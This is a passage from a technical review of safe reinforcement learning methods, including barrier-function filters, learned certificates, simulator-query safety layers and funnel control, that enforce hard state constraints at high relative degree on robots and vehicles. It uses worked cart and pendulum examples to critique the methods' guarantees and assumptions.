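The new multiplier is much larger. Suppose the rescaled cart is at y = 0.2 with ẏ = 0.3, where the inequality requires ÿ ≤ 0.2. The track has an unknown slope, and the model predicts ÿ = u + 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With no margin, the highest permitted command is u = 0.1. With ζ = 0, the margins change it as follows:

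| Required probability | Gaussian margin | Highest u | Cantelli margin | Highest u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| 99% | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | −0.05 | 1.58 | −1.48 |
| 99.998% | 0.21 | −0.11 | 11.2 | −11.1 |

The cart cannot brake harder than u = −1, so the Cantelli version has no solution at 99.9 per cent. The last row shows what the designer needs at each step to be 99 per cent sure that the inequality holds throughout a 500-step run.

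The cart doesn't need the larger margin. The rate of change of its position is velocity, which the sensors measure, so L_f h and its gradient have no uncertainty. The inequality is then linear in the only unknown, ÿ, and the Gaussian columns apply. The same is true for any r if the sensors measure all of the generalized inertia, which the buffer method of Bouvier and colleagues already requires. Khojasteh and colleagues don't build in these known relationships, so their Gaussian process has to learn even that the rate of change of an angle is the angular velocity.

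The method was tested on one simulated pendulum, which had to stay out of the region between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. It started at 75 degrees, with gravity pulling it toward the region, and received mostly random commands at first. The filter rejected commands that would have driven it into the region, and the pendulum stayed out while the model learned the dynamics accurately. This shows that the method can work on a system with two state variables. However, the theorem on holding the input constant between control updates covers only relative degree r = 1, so the pendulum's chance constraint applies only at the updates.

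### Learning during flight

Pan and colleagues use a neural network instead, and train it while the vehicle flies. They assume that

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

with f and g known. The network learns only the residual d, such as the push of the wind, which may change over time. To avoid differentiating noisy measurements, they integrate the combined model from one measured state to the next and train the network on the prediction error. This kind of model is called a *neural ordinary differential equation*. The filter runs 100 times a second with the latest finished network, while the next one trains on the last 10 seconds of data.

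In simulation, the vehicle's target path was a circle inside a forbidden sphere, so the filter had to act constantly. An unmodelled force also pulled the vehicle toward the centre. The vehicle spent 95.8 per cent of the time inside the sphere with a plain HOCBF filter, and 46.8 per cent with a network trained from scratch during the run. With a network pretrained on 40 seconds of data, it never entered the sphere.

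When the force alternated between pulling and pushing, the vehicle spent 68.5 per cent of the time inside with the pretrained network, worse than the 44.7 per cent with the plain filter. But its deepest intrusion was about 16 centimetres instead of about 51. A filter with a good model and no margin holds the vehicle right at the boundary, where small errors put it on either side.

The flights near the fan had a similar result. With the plain filter, the vehicle spent 31 per cent of the time in the forbidden region. Adding a network pretrained on 350 seconds of flight data cut this to 15.9 per cent. Without pretraining, the network could learn about the wind only by flying through it, and the share rose to 35.3 per cent. Its deepest intrusion was about 33 centimetres, compared with 19 for the plain filter. Pan and colleagues prove no error bound for this controller and leave a probabilistic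 guarantee to future work.

### Neural Barriers

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, add the missing bound, D, using *conformal prediction*, which sets an interval around a prediction based on the size of recent errors. Whenever a new network is ready, the controller clears its record of errors and collects new ones from data the network has not trained on. For 90 per cent confidence, D is the 90th percentile of these errors, with recent errors weighted more heavily. The filter then enforces the HOCBF inequality for the worst residual within D of the prediction.

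In the simulations with one obstacle and an alternating force, the vehicle never entered the forbidden sphere. Its average distance from the surface was 0.36 metres, compared with 1.59 metres for a robust filter that used a worst-case bound and no learned model. The confidence target was only 60 per cent, because a higher one made the vehicle's motion too conservative at the start. Across the simulations with a network trained online, the true residual lay inside the interval 57 to 67 per cent of the time.

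The interval was therefore wrong about 40 per cent of the time without causing a violation. Many of the errors probably were brief or pushed the vehicle away from the obstacle. These runs were much safer than a 60 per cent guarantee implies, so the theorem doesn't explain their safety.

The hardware test used a 38-gram quadrotor, two obstacles, a stronger wind of 27 km/h and a 90 per cent target. Averages over five flights were as follows:

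| Controller | Time too close to an obstacle | Average distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Robust filter, no learning | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Neural Barriers, first trained on about 20 s of flight | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, first trained on about 4 s of flight | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, pretrained on 150 s | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural Barriers, pretrained on 150 s and then another 150 s | 1.38% | 0.12 m |
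| Older adaptive filters | 53% | 0.06 m |

This is a large improvement on the older adaptive filters, which assume the residual is a known matrix times a constant vector. But the robust filter was safer than every version of Neural Barriers. Learning let the quadrotor fly closer to the obstacles, but with slightly more violations. These violations are consistent with a 90 per cent guarantee but not with a hard one.

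There is also a problem with the bound. To measure the network's error, the controller needs the true residual, which no sensor reports. In the flights, Pan and colleagues estimated it from differences between successive states, and they acknowledge that D is then only as good as the estimate. Their theorem avoids the estimate by using the error q in the predicted state:

error in d ≤ L/2 + (L_h + 2)q

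L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the learned residual, and L bounds how fast the difference between the two residuals can change along the trajectories.

The proof uses the predicted and true trajectories over a full second, but the published algorithm measures q after one sampling interval, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulations. If the wind adds a constant acceleration of 0.5 and the network predicts zero, the predicted velocity is off by 0.005 after 0.01 seconds. L and L_h are zero because both residuals are constant, so the formula gives a bound of 0.01 on an acceleration error that is actually 0.5.

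Applying the same argument to a single interval of length Δt gives a valid bound, q/Δt + LΔt/2, which is 0.5 in this example. This bound would also shrink the L/2 term a hundredfold. That term made the controller very cautious in the simulations. With the alternating force and one obstacle, it stayed about 2.6 metres from the surface, farther than the robust filter did. However, dividing q by 0.01 multiplies sensor noise by 100, so a velocity error of 1 mm/s adds 0.1 m/s² to D.

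### Two methods that learn the whole model

The methods of Pan and colleagues start from known f and g, whereas *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns a model from a million recorded transitions. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict the change in state over one time step, in a form that is affine in the action. A filter then corrects the reinforcement learning policy during training, using a margin proportional to the predicted standard deviation. When no action satisfies the constraint, the filter can relax it at a penalty.

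CAPSULE was tested on speed limits for three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. Over five training runs on each, it had fewer violations than three algorithms that cap the expected cost, with similar returns.

These limits have relative degree one because forces change velocity directly. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines relative degree in discrete time as the number of steps before the input appears in the output. By that definition, a position limit has relative degree two in a simulator that updates position from the old velocity. CAPSULE predicts only one step ahead, so its inequality for such a limit wouldn't contain the action.

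Narava and colleagues describe the constraints as provable, but their evidence for safety is empirical. Their margin averages the noise level that each network predicts and omits the disagreement between networks, the usual sign of missing data. The printed formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state before evaluating h. For an upper speed limit, h = v_max − v, so this loosens the constraint. With a limit of 2, a predicted speed of 2.05 and a margin of 0.1, the filter would evaluate h at 1.95 and classify the state as safe. The experiments may have used the correct sign.

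Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go further and learn the barrier function as well. Their method, PECTS, doesn't need the plant to be affine in the input. An ensemble predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of the next state. At each step, the controller samples many input sequences, simulates them with the ensemble, and replaces the unsafe beginnings of sequences with safe ones. A predicted step from s is acceptable if

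h(μ) − L_h √(tr Σ) ≥ κh(s)

where L_h is now the Lipschitz constant of the learned barrier function, tr Σ is the sum of the predicted variances and κ = 0.95. If five attempts find no acceptable plan, the controller drops the constraint and looks for the plan with the best safety margin.

PECTS handles relative degree two. One of its simulated robots has acceleration as its input, and the sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe based partly on their velocity toward each obstacle. The learned h therefore depends on velocity, like the stopping-distance rule, and responds to the input after one step. This requires the sensor's labels to reflect how fast the robot can safely approach an obstacle.

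Kaypak and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. The bound holds only if the learned safe set lies inside the true one and each plan has enough slack to cover the model's error. They don't provide a way to bound that error for a trained ensemble.

Even with a perfect model, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set weakens quickly with time. For the accelerating robot, with the noise level used in the simulations and h starting at its maximum of 1, the bound is less than one in a billion over 25 steps (half a second), about 86 per cent over 100 steps, and practically 100 per cent over a 1,000-step episode. This happens because the condition lets h shrink by 5 per cent at every step, so after a few seconds the guaranteed value of h is smaller than the noise. A policy that stays well inside the safe set would have a much lower risk than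 the bound.

### What the error bounds take for granted

Most of these filters need the input to enter the dynamics linearly, which excludes the shuttle of Bouvier and colleagues. But CAPSULE's affine ensemble predicted the motion of its three robots about as well as an unrestricted ensemble, probably because an affine function approximates the dynamics well over a short time step. PECTS avoids the linearity assumption but has to search for an input by sampling.

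The residual d(x) of Pan and colleagues is more restrictive still, since it cannot depend on the input. If the rescaled cart's brakes deliver only 80 per cent of the commanded deceleration, the model makes no error while the cart coasts with u = 0, and D falls to zero. When the filter commands u = −1, the cart decelerates at 0.8, and the error jumps to 0.2 just when braking is needed. Conformal prediction will widen D only afterwards, because the recent errors it uses came from gentler driving.

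The confidence level of a Gaussian process depends on its prior, as it did for the polynomial models. Under a kernel in which the slope of the track varies over distances of about 0.2, samples 0.02 apart leave almost no uncertainty between them, so the model would give the narrow ramp almost no probability. Khojasteh and colleagues defend their smoothness assumption on the grounds that it holds for a large class of common kernels. This is true of functions drawn from those priors, but it isn't evidence that the plant resembles such functions.

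Conformal prediction needs no prior, but it assumes that the next error will resemble recent ones. Weighting the recent errors reduces the effect of changing conditions but doesn't remove it. The errors caused by the ramp would appear only once the cart was already on it.

Gaussian processes are also slow with large datasets because conditioning on k measurements requires on the order of k³ operations. Work on real-time use continues, for example in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025).

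For high relative degree, the HOCBF inequality contains derivatives of the model up to order r − 1, and these can be much more uncertain than the model's values. Under the squared exponential, a common kernel, with a length scale of 0.1, a prior uncertainty of 0.05 in a function's value becomes 0.5 in its slope and 8.7 in its second derivative. Pan and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because their training never differentiates measurements and software can compute the network's derivatives exactly. But D bounds only the error in the network's value, not the error in its derivatives. A ripple of 0.01 sin(50y) in the learned residual changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 0.5. Neural Barriers takes the slope from the network and adds no margin for this error.

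At relative degree two, a designer can avoid the problem by fixing the relation between position and velocity and learning only the acceleration, because the inequality then contains no derivative of the learned part. At relative degree three, this works only if the sensors also measure acceleration. None of these experiments goes beyond relative degree two.

A larger margin also makes it more likely that no permitted input satisfies the inequality. The guarantees for the Gaussian-process filter and Neural Barriers apply only while their optimization problems have a solution, and neither paper proves that one always exists. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists feasibility under model uncertainty as an open problem for controllers that must also satisfy a stability condition.

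## Safety without a dynamics model: queries, learned certificates and error feedback

Some methods provide guarantees that don't depend on a fitted model. A controller can test each command in a simulator before sending it, use a network trained on recorded motion to recognise safe states, or correct the measured error strongly enough that the details of the plant don't matter.

### An index that includes the approach speed

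Zhao and colleagues use a simulator. Their *implicit safe set algorithm* (ISSA) sits between a learning controller and a robot and replaces commands that fail a test. The test uses a *safety index* φ, which is zero or negative in the states worth protecting. For a robot that moves on a plane and must keep a distance of at least d_min from an obstacle, the index is

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − kḋ

Here d is the current distance, σ is a small margin, and n and k are positive numbers that the designer chooses. ḋ is negative when the robot approaches, so a faster approach gives a higher φ. The commands act on the robot's acceleration, so the distance has relative degree two and ḋ is its generalized inertia. Because φ includes ḋ, a command affects φ̇ directly.

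The test would be useless without that term. At a randomly chosen unsafe state, Zhao and colleagues found no command that lowered an index based on distance alone. Some commands lowered the index when it included the term, and more did so when k was larger.

For the rescaled cart, with n = 1, σ = 0 and distances measured from the wall, the index is y − 1 + kẏ. It is zero or negative when

ẏ ≤ (1 − y)/k

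which is the sloping edge of Bouvier and colleagues' buffer with β = 1/k. The two methods differ in what they allow inside it. ISSA only requires the next state to satisfy φ ≤ 0, so with k = 1 a cart at y = 0.2 and speed 0.3 may accelerate at full power. The dissipation condition would make the same cart brake at 0.3 or harder. ISSA pays for this freedom with simulator queries while the robot is running, whereas Bouvier and colleagues finish their queries beforehand.

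The designer has to choose k so that a safe command always exists. The worst case is a robot driving straight at an obstacle at its top speed v_max, because a small turn then has no immediate effect on the distance and only braking helps. With n = 1 and a maximum deceleration a, the index changes at the rate v_max − ka under full braking. It doesn't rise if

k ≥ v_max/a

so k must be at least the time the robot takes to stop from top speed. For other values of n the rule is

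n(σ + d_min^n + kv_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ a/v_max

This rule requires only the robot's top speed and braking power, not its equations of motion. It can limit speed much more than is needed to stop in time. If the original cart brakes at 2 m/s² and has a top speed of 4 m/s, k must be at least 2 seconds. One metre from the wall, the cart may then move at no more than 0.5 m/s, although it could stop in time from 2 m/s. Zhao and colleagues also found that raising k lowered the reward, so they recommend the smallest k that satisfies the rule.

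### Searching for a safe command

Where a barrier filter solves a quadratic program, ISSA finds a safe command by trial:

1. Simulate one step under the learning controller's command. If the new state passes the test, send the command.
2. Otherwise pick several random directions in the space of commands and move outward along each, doubling the step length, until the simulator finds a safe command or the search leaves the permitted range.
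3. Along each successful direction, halve the interval between the last unsafe and the first safe command until the boundary is located closely enough.
4. Send the safe command nearest to the original one.
5. If no direction succeeds, search a grid of commands, refining it until a safe one turns up.

The plant doesn't have to be affine in the input, since the search never uses the form of f. But the queries can take longer than a controller has. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 0.02 seconds for each action. In simulation, a search in ten directions took 0.076 seconds for a small robot with two inputs, and a search in twenty directions took 0.46 seconds for a four-legged robot with twelve inputs. Simulation accounts for about 98 per cent of the computing time, and Zhao and colleagues propose searching the directions in parallel, since none depends on another.

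### Conditions for the proof

The theorem says that a robot that starts in the set where d ≥ d_min and φ ≤ 0 never leaves it. It assumes the following:

- The robot's speed, acceleration and turning rate are bounded, and some command produces each combination of acceleration and turning rate within the bounds.
- At most one obstacle is critical at any time.
- The time step is either vanishingly short or below an explicit limit.

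*Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier conference paper by Zhao, He and Liu, covers only the case where the time step approaches zero. The longer version requires σ to exceed the distance the robot can close in one step. It also adds a rule that brings an unsafe robot back to safety in finite time, partly by preventing it from circling an obstacle forever.

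A simulation in the longer version shows why the step size matters. A robot that moved in steps of 0.01 seconds received commands calculated for steps a thousand times shorter, and its safety index jumped to a large positive value partway through the run. With commands calculated for the real step size, the index fell steadily below zero.

Zhao and colleagues describe the assumptions as easy to meet. This seems right for the bounds on speed, but requiring every acceleration to be available at all times assumes much of what a model would supply. A robot on a wet floor may not brake as hard as commanded, and a four-legged robot in mid-stride can't produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate. When a robot passes between two pillars, both may be critical at once, and the command that avoids one may bring the robot closer to the other.

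The proof that the grid search ends also has a small gap. It assumes that whenever a safe command exists, there is a box of safe commands. But if k equals its minimum and the time step is vanishingly short, a robot driving straight at an obstacle at top speed has only one safe deceleration, full braking, and a grid could miss it. Choosing k slightly above the minimum closes the gap.

### The Safety Gym results

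The main tests used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal, or push a box to one, while avoiding one or four circular hazards or pillars. Zhao and colleagues added ISSA to a policy trained with PPO and compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization and two other safe-learning methods on eight tasks, using five random seeds. ISSA had no violations on any task, during or after training. Constrained Policy Optimization, with its cost limit set to zero, incurred between 23 and 105 per cent of the cost of plain PPO.

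The reported reward averages 95% ± 9% of that of the other safe-learning methods, taken over 24 ratios, one for each pairing of a task with a rival method. The 9% is the standard deviation of those ratios, so it measures how much the results vary between tasks, not the uncertainty of the mean. The ratios range from 109% on a task with one pillar to 75% on a box-pushing task with one hazard, so the safety layer can reduce the reward by up to a quarter.

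On the four-legged robot, which has 80 state variables, ISSA also had no violations and earned the highest reward. The theorem can hardly explain this result, given what it assumes about acceleration.

In all these tests, ISSA queried the same simulator that moved the robot, so its predictions were exact. On a real robot the predictions would contain errors, and ISSA would need a safety margin like those in model-based filters. Zhao and colleagues leave handling the errors of a fitted network to future work.

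### Reachable sets from recorded motion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) replaces the live simulator with data recorded beforehand. Its safety layer checks a plan of several commands at once. For each step, the layer fits a linear map to the data and computes a polytope meant to contain every state the robot could reach. It enlarges the polytope to allow for noise, the error of the fit and the gaps between data points. If a polytope touches an obstacle, the layer adjusts the commands to move the polytope away.

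Every plan must end with the robot stationary. If the layer can't find a new safe plan in time, the robot finishes the old one and stops. This is the same idea as Yun and colleagues' backup policy, and it allows a short proof of safety by induction. A high relative degree doesn't make a position limit harder to enforce, because the polytopes track velocity as well as position.

The proof requires a valid Lipschitz constant and a valid bound on the gaps in the data. Selim and colleagues estimate the constant from samples, which gives only a lower bound. They used 500 recorded time steps per robot. One robot is a point mass with four state variables and two inputs, and a grid of 500 points over those six variables would have fewer than three values per variable. They say that 500 steps were enough in their experiments and leave a formal analysis open.

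With the layer, the learning algorithm had no collisions in any of four simulated tasks, including one with a six-rotor drone in wind. Without it, the algorithm collided at rates between 11 and 63 per cent. The layer took 30 to 72 milliseconds on average, fast enough for the ten decisions a second that the navigation tasks required.

### Training a certificate through a black box

*SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan) lists the need for a Lipschitz constant as a drawback of reachability methods. It instead trains a barrier function h and a policy together, both as neural networks. The training loss penalises three kinds of error: h below zero at a starting state, h at or above zero at a dangerous state, and ḣ + α(h) below zero at a state where h ≥ 0. If none of these errors occurred at any state, h would be a valid certificate for that policy.

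Only the penalty on ḣ depends on the policy, and its dependence runs through the plant. Estimating ḣ from the real next state gives the right value but no gradient for the policy. A fitted *nominal model* gives a gradient but the wrong value. SABLAS combines them by using the next state

s_nominal + (s_real − s_nominal)

and treating the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient. The sum equals the real next state, while the gradient comes from the nominal model.

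Suppose a cart is moving at 0.5 and its brakes deliver 80 per cent of what the policy commands. If the policy commands −0.5 for 0.1 time units, the nominal model, which assumes perfect brakes, predicts a speed of 0.45, but the real speed is 0.46. SABLAS uses the real speed in the loss, but its gradient assumes that each extra unit of command changes the speed by 0.1, when the true figure is 0.08. Training therefore adjusts the policy in the right direction but by slightly the wrong amount. If the nominal model had the wrong sign for this effect, training would adjust the policy in the wrong direction.

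The designer does not have to work out the relative degree, because h depends on the whole state and can learn to account for velocity. The tests included a drone, whose horizontal position has a relative degree of at least three, flying among 1,024 others, and a simulated ship avoiding 32 others. In 50 runs per method, SABLAS came close to 100 per cent on both safety and task completion, with about a tenth of the training samples that three safe-learning baselines used.

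The safety score measures improvement over a controller that ignores safety, so "close to 100 per cent" doesn't mean that almost every run was safe. If that controller spent 5 per cent of the time in danger and the learned one 0.1 per cent, the score would be 98 per cent.

In the paper's only theorem, Qin and colleagues prove that the loss has a gradient with respect to the policy and that its value becomes exact as the time step shrinks. They don't prove that training will bring the loss to zero, or that zero loss at the sampled states implies a valid certificate between them. They acknowledge that the barrier conditions may fail during testing even after the loss reaches zero, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that the certificate holds on the black-box system once training converges.

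### How PPO-Barrier avoids the nominal model

*Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents PPO-Barrier, which Bouvier and colleagues used as a baseline for their robot arm. PPO-Barrier also trains a barrier network on recorded transitions, but it gets the policy's gradient without a model of the plant.

The policy samples its commands from a distribution that the network sets, so training the network changes the probability of each recorded command. PPO-Barrier multiplies the barrier violation after a command by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, a technique called *importance sampling*. If a command that led to a violation becomes half as likely, the violation counts half as much. The recorded outcome stays fixed and only the ratio depends on the policy, so the gradient never passes through the plant.

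The method also checks the barrier condition over several steps instead of just one. A one-step check relies heavily on the barrier network's values, which are poor early in training. A longer check relies more on the observed trajectory, but random commands make it noisier. Yang, Jiang and colleagues combine the two checks to balance bias against variance.

They report "near-zero" violations on standard control problems, robot navigation and simulated driving. They claim no more than that for the method, and it did not achieve that on the robot arm. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes a method that aims for zero violations during training, but states that end-to-end formal guarantees are not the goal.

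A separate verification step can turn a trained certificate into a proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a controller and verifying its certificate until verification succeeds. But verification requires a formula for the dynamics or at least a bound on them. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) instead fits approximate certificates to sampled trajectories and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

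### Funnel control

*Funnel control* needs no simulator or training. It keeps a measured output y within a set distance of a reference y_ref, and is called a funnel because this distance may shrink over time. As the error approaches the edge of the funnel, the controller raises its gain without limit, which makes the control input strong enough to overcome the plant's own dynamics.

According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), the method dates from 2002 and at first covered only relative degree one. Early extensions to higher relative degree used backstepping and became impractically complicated as r grew. Berger, Lê and Reis found a simpler version in 2018. For one input and one output, it builds a chain of errors:

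e₀ = y − y_ref
e₁ = ė₀ + k₀e₀
…
e_(r−1) = ė_(r−2) + k_(r−2)e_(r−2)
u = −k_(r−1)e_(r−1)

Each gain is k_i = 1/(1 − e_i²/w_i²), where w_i is the half-width of the funnel for e_i. The gain is 1 when the error is zero and grows without limit as the error approaches w_i. By the theorem, if every error starts inside its funnel, every error stays inside forever and the input remains finite.

For r = 2, suppose the last error, e₁, stays within its funnel. Since ė₀ = e₁ − k₀e₀, and k₀ becomes very large near the edge of e₀'s funnel, ė₀ must point inward before e₀ reaches that edge. The velocity condition in a barrier chain works the same way. Keeping e₁ in its funnel is a relative-degree-one problem, which can be solved directly with the input.

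The rescaled cart stays between y = 0 and the wall at y = 1 if y_ref = 0.5 and w₀ = 0.5. The constraint only requires the cart to stay short of the wall, but the funnel also imposes a lower limit because it bounds the error on both sides. Backing away further requires a moving reference or a wider funnel. With w₁ = 1, the cart cannot come to rest closer to the wall than y = 0.89.

### What the theorem assumes about the plant

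The controller contains no plant parameters, but the theorem restricts the plant in several ways. *Fault tolerant funnel control for uncertain linear systems* (2019) and the survey *Funnel control* (2023) give these conditions:

- The designer knows the relative degree, and the plant has as many inputs as outputs.
- The input's effect on y^(r) never vanishes and always has the same known sign. With several inputs, the matrix of effects must have a positive definite symmetric part.
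- The *internal dynamics*, meaning the part of the state that y and its derivatives leave out, are input-to-state stable. They stay bounded as long as y and its derivatives do.

The cart meets all of these, but the pendulum of Bouvier and colleagues does not, because holding its pole at a constant lean requires its cart to accelerate forever. The angle can stay in its funnel while the cart runs off the end of the track. Bouvier and colleagues' own guarantee also ends when the cart leaves its permitted range, but it can at least cover the time before that.

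The chain also uses ẏ and, for higher r, further derivatives, which have to come from sensors or from differentiating a noisy signal. *Funnel control with input filter for nonlinear systems with arbitrary relative degree* (2026) removes this requirement by replacing the derivatives with filter signals. *Funnel control with input filter for nonlinear systems of relative degree two* (2025) covers the simpler case of r = 2.

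The most serious condition for a machine with hard limits concerns the size of the input. At y = 0.8 and speed 0.3, the cart is 0.2 from the wall and needs only 0.045 to stop. In the funnel above, k₀ is 1.56 and e₁ is 0.77, so the controller commands a deceleration of 1.88, but the cart's brakes can deliver only 1.

The theorem guarantees that the input stays finite but gives no advance bound on its size, which depends on the unknown plant. It even covers starts from which a real cart may not be able to brake hard enough. At y = 0.9 and speed 1, stopping before the wall takes a deceleration of at least 5. With a large enough w₁, this start lies within the funnels, and the controller commands whatever deceleration is needed. The shuttle is a clearer exception because its lift has a maximum over all angles of attack, so no gain can produce an arbitrarily large acceleration.

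### Guarding a learning controller with a funnel

A funnel controller, which follows a reference without learning, can protect a learning controller. Lanza, Dennstädt and colleagues did this with a version they developed that measures the plant at intervals and holds its input constant in between. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) describes how an *activation threshold* λ between 0 and 1 divides the funnel into a safe inner region and a critical outer one. The learning controller acts freely in the inner region. When the error passes the threshold, the funnel controller takes over and pushes the error back.

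With λ = 0.75 in the cart's funnel, the learning controller controls the cart at y = 0.5 and speed 0.5, where e₁ is 0.5. At y = 0.8 and speed 0.3, where e₁ is 0.77, the funnel controller takes over. The learning controller can be untrained or unsuitable for the plant, because the proof doesn't depend on what it does in the inner region.

The sampling interval has to be short enough that the error can't cross the outer region between two measurements. If e₁ can change by at most 5 per time unit, the controller has to measure at least every 0.05 time units. The designer therefore needs a bound on how fast the plant can move, and the input must be strong enough to reverse the fastest possible drift. Unlike in the continuous version, the designer can use these bounds to calculate the required input size beforehand and compare it with what the actuators can deliver.

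A threshold λ close to 1 makes the funnel controller react late and command high peaks, as noted in *Two-component controller design to safeguard data-driven predictive control* (2025), which pairs a funnel controller with a predictive controller that works from recorded data. But a low threshold interrupts the learning controller more often. In *Safe continual learning in model predictive control with prescribed bounds* (2023), the learning component uses the plant's output and the funnel controller's interventions to improve its model. A better model should need fewer interventions, but the guarantee holds even if the model never improves.

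### The routes compared

The table covers these methods and those from earlier sections. "Any" in the third column means the theory sets no upper limit on r, though few experiments go beyond r = 2.

Several methods offer hard state constraints at relative degree three or more without the plant's equations. High Relative Degree POLICEd RL, Lipschitz-based certificates and the reachability layer all rely on a number, ε or L, that samples alone cannot establish. Funnel control doesn't need that number, but it assumes that the input can be arbitrarily large or, in its sampled form, that bounds on the dynamics are known.

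| Route | What the designer needs | Highest r proved | Guarantee | Input limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped expected cost (Achiam and colleagues) | Trial runs | Not relevant | Average cost only | Respected |
| High-order barrier filter (Xiao and Belta) | f and g | Any | Hard, if every condition in the chain holds at the start | Designer must check that a solution exists |
| Filter with a backup policy (Yun and colleagues) | Differentiable model, backup policy | Any | Hard, from states the backup policy can recover from | Built in |
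| POLICEd RL (Bouvier and colleagues) | Queries, valid ε | 1 | Hard, within the region where the buffer is defined | Checked at the vertices |
| High Relative Degree POLICEd RL (Bouvier and colleagues) | Queries, valid ε, map T | Any | Hard, until the state leaves the buffer through another face | Checked at the vertices |
| Lipschitz-based certificate (Samari and colleagues) | Dense samples, valid L | Any | Hard, for a fixed policy | Part of the policy |
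| Scenario-based certificate (Rickard and colleagues) | Runs from random starts | Any | Bound on the risk per run | Part of the policy |
| Gaussian-process filter (Khojasteh and colleagues) | r, h and a suitable kernel | 2 | Chosen probability, at control updates only when r = 2 | Solution may not exist |
| Neural Barriers (Pan and colleagues) | f and g, apart from a residual independent of the input | Any, if the error bound also covers the residual's derivatives | Chosen probability | Solution may not exist |
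| PECTS (Kaypak and colleagues) | Recorded data, safety labels, bound on model error | Any, if the learned h is valid | Probability over a fixed number of steps | Constraint dropped if no plan meets it |
| ISSA (Zhao and colleagues) | Simulator at run time, top speed, braking power | 2 | Hard, for planar robots with one critical obstacle | Built into the choice of k |
| Reachability layer (Selim and colleagues) | Recorded data, valid L, stopping manoeuvre | Any | Hard, from a safe start | Built in |
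| *SABLAS*, PPO-Barrier and CAPSULE | Recorded data, plus a nominal model for SABLAS | None | Low violation rates in tests | Respected |
| Funnel control (Berger, Lê and Reis) | r, sign of the input's effect, stable internal dynamics, derivatives of y | Any | Hard, within a band around a reference | Assumes unlimited input |
| Sampled funnel guard (Lanza and colleagues) | The same, plus bounds on the dynamics | Any | Hard, whatever the learning controller does | Required size follows from the bounds |

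## When the guarantee holds in closed loop

Among the methods in the table, High Relative Degree POLICEd RL comes closest to solving the original problem. But even with a valid ε, its theorem applies only if the state enters the buffer slowly enough and stays within the buffer's other limits, and if the actuators can carry out the policy's commands immediately. The examples below use the rescaled cart, with a buffer from y = 0 to the wall at y = 1 and β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

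### Arriving slowly enough

The theorem covers a trajectory only from the moment it is strictly below all the upper bounds. The rescaled cart therefore has to reach y = 0 at a speed below 1, but the theorem does not require the policy to slow it down beforehand. If the cart starts from rest at y = −2 and accelerates at full power, it reaches y = 0 at speed 2. Even with full braking from there, it would need 2 units of distance to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 1.4. The policy can still pass every vertex check, because the checks cover only states inside the buffer.

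Training with a reward that penalises crashes usually makes the policy reach the buffer more slowly, but doesn't guarantee it. The designer can measure arrival speeds in runs from random starts and bound the risk of a fast arrival, using the same method as for whole trajectories. The hard guarantee inside the buffer then depends on this probabilistic bound.

A limit on speed outside the buffer would be stronger. The cart's speed has relative degree one, so the earlier POLICEd RL method could in principle enforce this limit with a second affine region. But a fixed limit of 1 would slow the cart more than necessary when it is far from the wall. At y = −4, the cart could travel at speed 3 and still brake to speed 1 by the edge of the buffer.

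A speed limit based on braking distance avoids this drawback. *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses one in CAP, a safety layer for simulated robots that assemble parts. CAP allows fast motion far from the contact surface and lowers the limit to a calibrated touchdown speed near it. Calculating the limit requires the robot's inertia, the task geometry and the low-level controller's settings, so CAP would not work on a black-box system.

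### Leaving through another face

For r = 2, leaving the buffer through ẏ = 0 is harmless because y has stopped approaching the limit. Leaving through the bounds on other state variables, such as the position of the pendulum's cart, is more serious.

For a uniform pole 0.6 metres long that is falling to the right, the small-angle equation is roughly

θ̈ = (9.81θ − p̈)/0.4

Suppose the pole enters the buffer at 0.1 radians and almost 1 rad/s, and the policy meets the dissipation condition with equality throughout. By the time the pole stops, after 0.23 seconds, the cart has moved 0.10 metres to the right and gained 0.76 m/s. If the cart started at rest at 0.85 metres, it has passed the buffer's limit of 0.9 metres. If it was moving right at 0.3 m/s when the pole entered the buffer, it has exceeded the speed limit of 1 m/s.

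The theorem allows a worse case, in which the approximation error uses up the whole margin and leaves only θ̈ = −10θ̇. The pole then slows as it approaches 0.2 radians but never stops, and the cart has to keep accelerating at about 2 m/s² to hold it there. Starting from rest, the cart exceeds its speed limit after 0.36 seconds, and the guarantee no longer applies. The pole is then leaning at 0.197 radians.

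A continuous policy will probably keep braking the pole for a while after that moment. But at 1 metre the cart reaches the end of its range, where Bouvier and colleagues report that it bounces back and the velocities jump. Even if a cart moving at 0.76 m/s stopped instantly without bouncing, the pole would gain about 1.9 rad/s outward, nearly twice the buffer's maximum entry speed.

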